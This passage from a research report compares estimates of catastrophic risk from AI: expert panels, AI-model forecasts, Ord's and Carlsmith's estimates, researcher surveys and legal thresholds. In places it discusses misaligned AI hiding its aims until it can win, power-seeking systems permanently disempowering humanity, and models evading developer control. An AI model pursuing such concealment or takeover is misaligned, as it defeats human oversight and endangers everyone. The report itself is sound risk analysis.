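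The answers about causes also show how wide a range of events a threshold of fifty deaths includes, since a single airliner crash could meet it. Infrastructure errors and transport accidents are neither misuse nor takeover, and they rarely appear in arguments about extinction. A ranking limited to biological misuse, cyber misuse and takeover therefore omits some of the most likely causes of the smaller event. However, the panel's order is based on how often forecasters expected each cause, and the institute did not report a separate probability for each one.

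Forecasters disagreed about whether a disaster would go on to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller events to serve as warnings and lead governments to impose protective rules in time. This argument concerns the chance of going from the lower threshold to the higher one, and its strength depends on the source of the risk. For example, it applies better to a series of damaging cyberattacks, which would give governments many chances to respond, than to a misaligned AI that hid its aims until it could win, which might not give them any.

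### Two panels that are hard to reconcile

Wave 9 also provides a check on the Delphi study. The Wave 9 experts thought that if the smaller event happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Combined with their 62% forecast for the event, that implies about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure, 21% by 2030, for weapons and cyberattacks alone.

The Delphi figure is higher than the Wave 9 figure, even though its death threshold is a million and Wave 9's is 50. If the two panels held the same views, the Wave 9 figure should usually be higher, because it also covers every kind of AI-driven event and has the same $100 billion threshold. The gap could arise because the Delphi definition includes harms such as the loss of democracy, which Wave 9 leaves out, or because the Delphi figure is a mean rather than a median. The Delphi panel may also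 have been more worried about AI, since some participants had nominated themselves. Whatever the reason, the death threshold can't be the only important difference between studies of this kind.

Wave 9's cybercrime forecasts show how close ordinary losses could come to the damage threshold. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. Forecasters expected much of the increase to come from AI-assisted deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages. These figures combine losses from huge numbers of separate frauds rather than measuring single events.

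### Epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths

One of the institute's studies, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), avoids the problem of money by counting only deaths. LLMs are large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

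A "human-caused" event could be an accidental release as well as an attack, and an attacker might not use AI, so most of the baseline may have little to do with AI misuse. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is a better measure of the risk the experts thought AI would add.

The baseline nearly matches the power law that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for biological attacks, which gives a 0.32% yearly chance of more than 100,000 deaths if there is one attack a year. The formula fits past attacks poorly, so the match may be a coincidence, and some of the experts probably knew the earlier research. Even so, the match shows that the panel's baseline was not unusually high.

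If the yearly risk stayed constant for 25 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 7% at the baseline rate and 31% at the higher rate. Under the power law, an epidemic that has killed 100,000 people has about a 1.1% chance of going on to kill a tenth of humanity. At the higher rate, the chance of a global catastrophe over 25 years would therefore be 0.4%, a fifth of the 2% that Wave 9's experts gave for all AI-related causes by 2050.

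If the chance of escalation were 5% instead of 1.1%, biological risk would be about 1.9%, which could account for nearly all of the Wave 9 forecast. Neither figure is an estimate of biology's true share, because the calculation combines two panels that may not agree. But it shows that the survey of epidemics does not settle how the risks rank when the threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity.

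The participants also considered protective measures. In two of their scenarios, AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that two kinds of measures together would bring the risk in 2028 back close to the baseline in both scenarios. The first kept the most advanced models under their developers' control and made the models' safety filters harder to defeat. The second required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

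These forecasts make the ranking of biological misuse unusually sensitive to policy. If safeguards worked as the experts expected, they would remove most of a fivefold increase in risk. In the Delphi study, by comparison, mitigations roughly halved the probability of catastrophe from misalignment. Biological misuse could therefore rank above takeover without safeguards and below it with effective ones, even at the same casualty threshold.

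### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by AI models. The first version used four leading models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts.

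The models' first forecasts for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity were higher than those of Wave 9's experts, especially after 2030.

| AI kills a tenth of humanity | AI models | Wave 9 experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four models' forecasts vary widely around the median. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5%, which is below the human experts' forecast, and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. With so few models, replacing one could change the median substantially. The forecasts also depend on AI progress. When each model assumed that the best AI system in March 2027 would score at the upper quartile of that model's own forecast on a capabilities index, the forecast risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

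The institute consults AI models because the best of them are now about as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench, its regular forecasting test. They can also answer hundreds of questions without getting tired. But average accuracy on questions that resolve soon may be a poor guide to accuracy on rare disasters decades away. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made worse forecasts for quantities that grow faster and faster and might suddenly change course. They give finance and epidemics as common examples.

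Catastrophic risk from AI may well behave in this way, and the dashboard's forecasts imply that it does. The models gave a 0.01% chance of a global catastrophe from AI in the first twelve months. For the cumulative risk to reach 0.47% by the end of 2030, the yearly risk must then average about 0.14%, fourteen times as much, and it roughly doubles again between 2031 and 2050. The finding by Merrill and colleagues is a reason to be careful about assuming that the newest models forecast these risks best, though it doesn't show whether the numbers are too high or too low.

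### What the dashboard can test

The dashboard is well suited to testing whether rankings reverse. The same models forecast harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents at several levels of severity, so a change of panel could not explain a change in the order. They also forecast disempowerment separately, so a takeover with few deaths is still counted. The forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute highlighted at the launch can't test this, because they treat AI as one source and use only the threshold of a tenth of humanity. The models' median of 6% by 2050 is compatible with any ranking of biological misuse, cyber misuse and takeover.

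Each severity level has an equivalent in illness or economic damage, so $220 billion in damage counts as much as 100,000 deaths. The questions about incidents also cover cumulative harm, so many small incidents can add up to a large one. Any comparison across severities would need to account for these two features of the design, which are both likely to favour cyber incidents.

Wave 9's cybercrime forecasts imply that losses reported to the FBI for 2026 to 2031 would total about $217 billion with slow AI progress and $312 billion with rapid progress, if losses rise steadily between the years for which experts gave figures. The first total is about the cost equivalent of 100,000 deaths, and the second is well above it. AI would be responsible for only part of these losses, but the totals leave out unreported crimes and most losses outside the United States. At this level, cyber risk could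 rank first even if the models' forecasts included no cyberattack that killed more than a few dozen people.

Biological risk would be less affected, since an epidemic that cost $220 billion would probably also kill many people. If cyber risk led at 100,000 deaths or $220 billion but fell behind at higher thresholds, the most likely reason would be that ordinary losses from crime can't reach the higher dollar amounts. The reversal would be real under the dashboard's definitions, but it would be little guide to how many people each source might kill.

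### The causes AI models name for extinction

Kauk asked AI models a simpler question and let them choose a cause. In November 2026, 241 models from 33 developers estimated, without searching the web, the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 10%, and nine-tenths of the estimates were between 3.5% and 15.8%. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate was 7.0% at the lowest prices and 13.2% at the highest.

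The models then chose the most likely main cause from four categories. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of answers, competition between developers or countries for 10%, failures within organisations for 1%, and malicious use, including biological terrorism, for about 0%. This is close to the superforecasters' view that AI catastrophes are much more likely than engineered pathogens to end in extinction. Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgements, because the models were trained on human writing and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

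The 0% for malicious use also exaggerates the models' confidence. Each model could name only one main cause, so the answers can show which source ranks first but not how far behind the others are. If every model attributed 60% of the risk to loss of control and 40% to malicious use, they would all name loss of control, and malicious use would get 0% of the answers.

The answers from the two human panels and the AI models differ as one would expect if takeover matters relatively more at higher thresholds.

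| Threshold | Who answered | Higher in the ranking | Lower in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion | Wave 9 forecasters | Infrastructure errors, cyberattacks | People using AI as a weapon |
| 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | Delphi experts | Weapons and cyberattacks, 21% | Misalignment, about 17% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 241 AI models | Loss of control, 88% of answers | Malicious use, about 0% |

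The pattern is suggestive, but different respondents answered each question, and chance could explain the gap in the middle row. The different time horizons could also produce the pattern, even if the threshold had no effect. The Delphi forecasts stop in 2030, whereas Kauk's question has no end date, and a longer horizon favours a source of risk that develops late.

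## Estimates that count permanent loss of control as well as death

The AI models in Kauk's study estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kauk took those words from a survey of AI researchers, and many well-known estimates of AI risk use similar wording. The test is whether humanity could ever recover, rather than how many people die. The table applies this permanence test and three death thresholds to six imaginary events.

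| Event | 50 deaths | 10% of humanity | Extinction | Permanent loss of potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills a billion people and the survivors rebuild | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A pandemic kills a billion people and civilization never returns | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A cyberattack cuts off power for months and kills 300,000 people | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI systems take permanent control and kill 1,000 people | Yes | No | No | Yes |
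| AI systems take permanent control and kill nobody | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI systems rule for fifty years, kill nobody and then lose power | No | No | No | No |

Defining catastrophe as any permanent disaster, rather than only extinction, can raise its estimated probability, which raising a death threshold cannot do, because extinction is only one kind of permanent disaster.

The effect on a ranking depends partly on whether civilization recovers from pandemics. The worked example, which uses invented probabilities, assumed a 1% chance of a takeover that kills at least a million people and a further 3% chance of a lasting takeover that kills fewer. If all of these takeovers are permanent, the probability of takeover is 4% under the new test, up from 0.3% when only extinction counts. If civilization also has a 10% chance of never recovering from a pandemic that kills at least a tenth of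 humanity but not everyone, the probability for biological misuse rises from 0.003% to about 0.03%. Both probabilities grow by similar factors, so takeover's lead hardly changes, from 100 to one to about 120 to one. If civilization always recovered from pandemics that left survivors, the lead would be more than 1,300 to one.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the usual argument for ranking takeover first. They think humanity could probably survive large cyberattacks and new biological weapons, but not AI systems capable of permanently disempowering it. They also think disempowerment would plausibly lead to extinction, because the systems might kill people who could build rivals or, as a side effect of pursuing other goals, destroy what people need. If they are right, a takeover that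 caused permanent loss of control would nearly always cause extinction too, so the choice between counting one or the other matters mainly for pandemics.

Counting permanent loss of control can also add more kinds of misuse to an estimate. A government might use AI surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow, and Kauk listed propaganda, censorship and surveillance under malicious use. Such a regime could destroy humanity's potential, but it's less clear that it would disempower "the human species", since some humans would still be in charge.

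### Ord's odds for the next century

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* includes three kinds of outcome in the destruction of humanity's long-term potential: extinction, a collapse of civilization from which people never recover, and a dystopia from which they never escape. In 2020 Ord gave these odds of such a catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Source | Odds |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
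| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All sources, including others not listed here | 1 in 6 |

The risk in the first row is close to misaligned takeover. Ord based his 1 in 10 estimate partly on the view, common among AI researchers at the time, that AI had about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. The estimate therefore implies roughly a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives.

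Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. That margin gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI and about 1% to 10% for engineered pandemics. These ranges overlap, so Ord's figures give only moderate support for ranking AI first. The range for nuclear war, 0.03% to 0.3%, is well below both.

Ord's odds are much higher than most of the tournament's extinction forecasts, apparently because Ord expects AI and engineered pandemics to be more dangerous than the superforecasters do. The broader definition doesn't explain the gap. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the superforecasters' 0.01%, and the one for AI is 26 times their 0.38%. If the definition were the main difference, the figures for nuclear war should also be far apart, because a nuclear war could cause an unrecoverable collapse without killing everyone. But Ord's figure for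 nuclear war, 0.1%, is close to their 0.074%.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk published in 2024, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, Ord described some changes that lowered risk, such as faster vaccine development, and others that raised it, such as more intense competition between AI companies. The talk did not replace the 2020 table with new odds.

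### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the risk of AI takeover into steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. He estimated the chance of each step happening by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

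| Step | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
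| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

None of the steps mentions deaths. The closest to a casualty threshold is the $1 trillion in damage, which is ten times the damage threshold that Saeri and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute use. Stopping at that step would give a risk of 14% instead of 5%. Carlsmith thought people would probably keep $1 trillion in damage from leading to permanent disempowerment, because they would notice the early failures and correct them. The last step allows for a small chance that a future run by AI would turn out well.

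The estimate is a product of six guesses, so small changes in the same direction can change it a lot. If each of the first five probabilities were ten percentage points higher, the estimate would be 12%. Carlsmith published reviews of the report by other researchers, whose overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the report's estimate to more than 10% without revising the individual steps.

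The chain covers only misaligned AI, so it can't rank takeover against biological or cyber misuse. It does help locate disagreements. Someone who thinks developers will find safe systems easy to build disagrees with the third step, and someone who expects governments to shut down dangerous systems in time disagrees with the fifth.

### Comparing estimates with different end dates

Ord's figure covers a century and Carlsmith's about fifty years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a study of how fast AI developers should proceed, contains a formula that makes them comparable. The study treats irreversible loss of control as a hazard, meaning the chance that it happens in a given period if it hasn't happened yet. If the hazards over the whole period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is

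P = 1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. Converting each estimated probability back into a total hazard and dividing by the number of years it covers gives an average yearly hazard.

| Estimate | Probability | Period | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Next 100 years | 0.1% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% | To 2070 | 0.1% |
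| Carlsmith, 2022 | More than 10% | To 2070 | More than 0.2% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 25% | To 2100 | 0.4% |

Carlsmith's first estimate is half of Ord's, but the two imply the same average risk per year. Samotsvety's forecast concerns misaligned takeover and comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The last column assumes that risk is spread evenly over time. This is unrealistic, since nobody expected much risk of takeover in the early 2020s, so the column is useful only for comparing the estimates.

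Some estimates also apply only to a particular kind of future. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of AI development, uses a 75% probability of catastrophe in an example where AI progresses at full speed through the period when it overtakes people. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, about thirteen times Ord's, over a much shorter time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that the probability for a full-speed race should be higher than one that also covers slower and safer futures.

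In the same study, competition between developers raises the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, compared with a common safety rule, if the full-speed probability is 75%, but by only 21 points if it is 25%. A modeller who used an extinction estimate as an estimate of loss of control could therefore badly misjudge the benefit of coordination.

### Christiano's estimates under several tests

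Most forecasters estimate the probability of only one outcome, so their numbers can't show how much the definition of catastrophe matters. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, estimated the probability of several in his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
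| Humanity damages its future irreversibly in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Christiano gave an 11% chance that most people die because of a takeover, so most people would survive in half of the takeovers. He put the chance that most people die for any of these reasons at 20%, less than half of his 46% for irreversible damage to humanity's future. The post gives no separate figure for extinction, which would have to be lower than 20%.

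Christiano attributes 11 of the 20 percentage points to takeover when the test is whether most people die, and 22 of the 46 when it is permanence. The broader test therefore doubles the risk from takeover but slightly reduces its share of the total, because it also adds dystopias and other failures that he doesn't blame on takeover. War and terrorism stay at 9%, so they fall from nearly level with takeover to far behind it, as one would expect of misuse under a test of permanence.

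Christiano described the numbers as very rough and said they varied from day to day, so the difference between 11% and 9% means little. The gap between 22% and 9% is more substantial, although it is still one person's opinion.

### What AI researchers answer

The survey that Kauk copied is by AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. The group surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon" in a reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, but papers from November 2026 still cite the 2023 edition.

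That edition had four questions about the worst outcomes, and different researchers saw different versions of the three that mention disempowerment.

| What the question covered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 5% | 9% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
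| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The bottom row can't be right as one person's view. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it should be less likely than all of them together. The 2022 survey had the same inconsistency. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that it arose because different groups answered each question and the typical answer was near the boundary between 5% and 10%. A slight difference between groups can move the median from one to the other. Naming a cause may also make the outcome easier to imagine.

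The means also seem to contradict each other in another way. An "extremely bad" outcome should include extinction and severe disempowerment, and the question assumes that very capable AI exists, but its mean is only 9%, compared with 16.2% for the single question about extinction or disempowerment. One explanation, from the discussion of *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition*, is that some researchers think severe disempowerment would be good. The format probably matters too. Researchers had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which reminds people to leave room for the others. They had no such reminder when answering the single question.

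Limiting the question to the next 100 years makes little difference to the answers, which suggests that most researchers who worry about these outcomes expect them within a century. No version of the question separates death from disempowerment. A researcher who answers 5% might be thinking of extinction or of a peaceful but permanent takeover, so the number of deaths could be anything from zero to the whole population. The survey also has no matching question about engineered pandemics, so its results can't be used to rank the two risks.

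Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the survey because many questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. His complaint gets some support from *What are AI researchers worried about?*, in which O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3% named existential risks when they could answer in their own words. This is consistent with a median of 5%, because a person can give a disaster a 5% chance and still mention something more immediate when asked what worries them.

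The choice of respondents makes an even bigger difference. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the question about extinction or disempowerment. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, three times the AI researchers' mean. They had chosen to attend, they answered more than two years after the researchers, and the organisers had added a note to the question that AI development would continue unimpeded.

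In a survey of AI researchers reported in November 2026, more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This is a view about policy and can't be used as a newer estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment. A researcher might want a slowdown because they put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, or because they worry about jobs or cyberattacks. Another might put the risk at 10% and oppose a slowdown because they expect rival countries to carry on.

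### A definition that leaves out peaceful takeovers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration among 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

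They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", which could happen in either of two ways:

- The world's economic output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years.
- The world's population stays below one million for at least a million years.

In both cases the collapse has to begin before 2100. World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so the economy would have to shrink by about 99% and never recover.

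In one hypothetical case, AI systems take permanent control in 2060, and ten billion people live comfortably under their rule in an economy worth $200 trillion a year. Nobody is ever allowed to change how the world is run. Under the institute's definition, this is not an existential catastrophe, because output is 200 times the threshold for collapse and the population is 10,000 times the threshold. It would count as disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey, as strict loss of control on the scale used by Stix and colleagues, and probably as a dystopia for Ord.

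If AI systems kept five million people in poverty and ran a vast economy for their own purposes, the outcome might not count as an existential catastrophe under this definition, because the population would exceed one million and the machines' production might keep world output above $1 trillion. The definition is therefore much closer to extinction than to loss of control, and it gives almost no weight to takeovers that leave many people alive. The institute's newer Automated AI Risk Outlook forecasts disempowerment separately.

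Over eight weeks, the median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%, leaving a gap of more than 160-fold. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

The institute also asked about a wider range of harm over the next thousand years. Participants estimated the combined chance of

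- extinction caused by AI, whether intentionally, unintentionally or through misuse;
- a 50% fall in population caused by misaligned AI;
- average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse.

The sceptics' median estimate was 30%, which is 250 times their estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median was 40%, about twice its estimate for existential catastrophe by that date.

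The study can't separate the effect of the broader definition from that of the longer horizon, which grew from 77 years to a thousand. It therefore doesn't show that the two groups had mainly disagreed about a definition. The sceptics tended to think the world changes slowly, so the extra time probably accounts for much of their increase. The broader outcomes still don't include a comfortable life under permanent AI rule, because a future in which people rate their lives at 8 out of 10 would not meet any of the three conditions, though a temporary fall in well-being might meet one.

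One of the groups' main disagreements was whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI. This matters a lot for estimates of extinction but little for estimates of loss of control, because an AI could rule the world without killing everyone. Sceptics who accepted the rest of the argument but doubted that an AI would manage to kill everyone could therefore give a low probability of existential catastrophe and a much higher one of permanent takeover.

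The institute tried to address control more directly by asking when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. It noted that participants might not see this as bad. The question also doesn't specify whether people have lost control if they always follow the advice of AI systems that really serve their interests.

### How estimates change their meaning in retelling

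The best-known example of an estimate whose meaning has changed comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In a 2023 podcast interview that Scher and colleagues quote, he put the chance of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization at 10–25%. The figure covered faults in the AI itself; misuse by people, organisations or countries; conflict set off by AI; and society failing to cope with the changes. When giving the estimate, he did not mention extinction or say that the damage would be permanent.

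*The AI Risk Spectrum* includes the same 10–25% in a list of individual estimates of extinction risk. The list also includes Christiano's 46%, which was his total for all irreversible damage to humanity's future and more than twice his estimate of the chance that most people die. The text warns that definitions of "doom" vary, but a reader who looks only at the list would think the numbers all refer to the same outcome.

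In 2025 Amodei gave Axios a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". A year later, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an Axios article about the odds of extinction, listed that figure beside Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction. The article also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Amodei's percentage is similar, but his estimate is too vague to confirm Hubinger's.

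Survey estimates that combine extinction and disempowerment have also been reported as the probability of extinction alone. When AI Impacts published its 2023 results, Scientific American found headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the mean answer for the next 100 years, 14.4%, as extinction risk. Scher and colleagues write that many experts see about a 10% chance of extinction, and cite the survey among their evidence. None of these descriptions is a wild distortion, since extinction is part of what the researchers were estimating.

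News headlines similarly present warnings about loss of control as being about extinction or survival. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". In a statement that Axios quotes, Christiano distinguished loss of control from death. He expected people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, and added that "most people could die" if that happens. In November 2026 Nikola Jurkovic, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, said that if development doesn't slow down, the chance that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered" by the end of 2030 is comparable to a coin toss. Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, quotes him correctly, but the headline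 mentions only survival.

These changes can distort a ranking as well as exaggerate a risk. If an analyst treats Amodei's figure as the chance that AI causes extinction and compares it with the superforecasters' 0.01% for engineered pathogens, AI looks at least a thousand times as dangerous. But Amodei's figure isn't limited to extinction, and it includes deliberate misuse of AI, so some of that probability may come from biological attacks.

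## Deaths or dollars in laws and company risk reports

Lawmakers and AI companies use definitions of catastrophe to decide which risks a developer must study, report and guard against. California sets its threshold at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI sets its threshold at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic and Google DeepMind give no general figure for casualties or damage.

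### California and New York

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

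- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The list includes biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control. The law covers expert help from an AI model in making a biological weapon, even if a person makes every decision. But it probably doesn't cover a cyberattack in which a hacker directs an AI system through each stage, because a human is overseeing the model. The law therefore leaves out much of what people usually mean by cyber misuse.

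Serious injuries count as much as deaths toward California's threshold. If AI had helped Aum Shinrikyo with its nerve gas attack in Tokyo, the thousands of injuries would have put the attack far above that threshold, although it killed too few people to pass a threshold of fifty deaths.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version, signed in December 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Amendments in March 2026 replaced that threshold with California's definition, almost word for word. An early draft of California's law, SB 53, had also set a higher threshold than the final law, requiring more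 than 100 casualties, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not count falls in share value as damage. Without this exclusion, a cyberattack that did little lasting harm might meet the threshold by reducing a large company's market value by $1 billion.

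Every year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. The list of definitions it must review doesn't include the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. Unless legislators change the damage threshold, inflation will slowly lower it in real terms. With inflation of 3% a year, $1 billion in twenty years would be worth about $550 million in today's money.

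### The European code and the companies' policies

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets no number of deaths or amount of damage for the "systemic" risks it covers. It names four risks that every company must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each one, companies must define measurable levels of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.

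The code requires companies to report incidents far below California's threshold for catastrophe. They have ten days to report a death that their model may have helped cause, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Authorities probably need to hear sooner about damage that could still spread, so a shorter deadline doesn't imply that the harm is worse than a death.

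The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. OpenAI tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" in its thresholds for biological and cyber misuse. The wording gives no death count or dollar amount, so an outsider can't tell whether "severe scale" means fifty deaths or fifty million.

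The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic addresses California's definition in a separate compliance document. Anthropic can therefore call a catastrophic risk very low in one document and significant in the other without contradicting itself, because the events could differ in size by a factor of millions.

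One of Anthropic's biological thresholds does specify a scale of harm, covering new weapons that could have consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. The April 2026 version required damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19, so Anthropic has since lowered the required severity. It also changed how much help a model must give. The earlier wording referred to significant help, which Anthropic said many models already gave if the wording was read literally. The newer wording requires a model to replace scarce human experts. It isn't clear whether the threshold as a whole became easier or harder to cross.

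### Dollars per death

Dividing each damage threshold by the matching casualty threshold gives an implied number of dollars per death. The table lists the laws and OpenAI's policy beside the research definitions. The casualty thresholds in the laws and OpenAI's policy count serious injuries as well as deaths.

| Definition | Casualties | Damage | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
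| Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million |
| Automated AI Risk Outlook | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| New York, as first signed | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| California, and New York as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | Very roughly $100 million |
| Wave 9 of the expert panel | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

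The highest figure for implied dollars per death is 20,000 times the lowest, but none of the figures is a valuation of life. New York's legislators doubled theirs by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 while keeping the damage threshold the same, and they presumably didn't think that lives had become twice as valuable.

Government agencies put a dollar value on preventing a death when they weigh the costs and benefits of a safety rule. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million in 2024. California's $20 million is fairly close, but probably by coincidence, particularly since California also counts serious injuries.

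### How a damage clause lifts cyberattacks

A disaster that keeps growing will pass the damage threshold first if it costs more dollars per death than the definition's ratio. Otherwise, it will pass the casualty threshold first.

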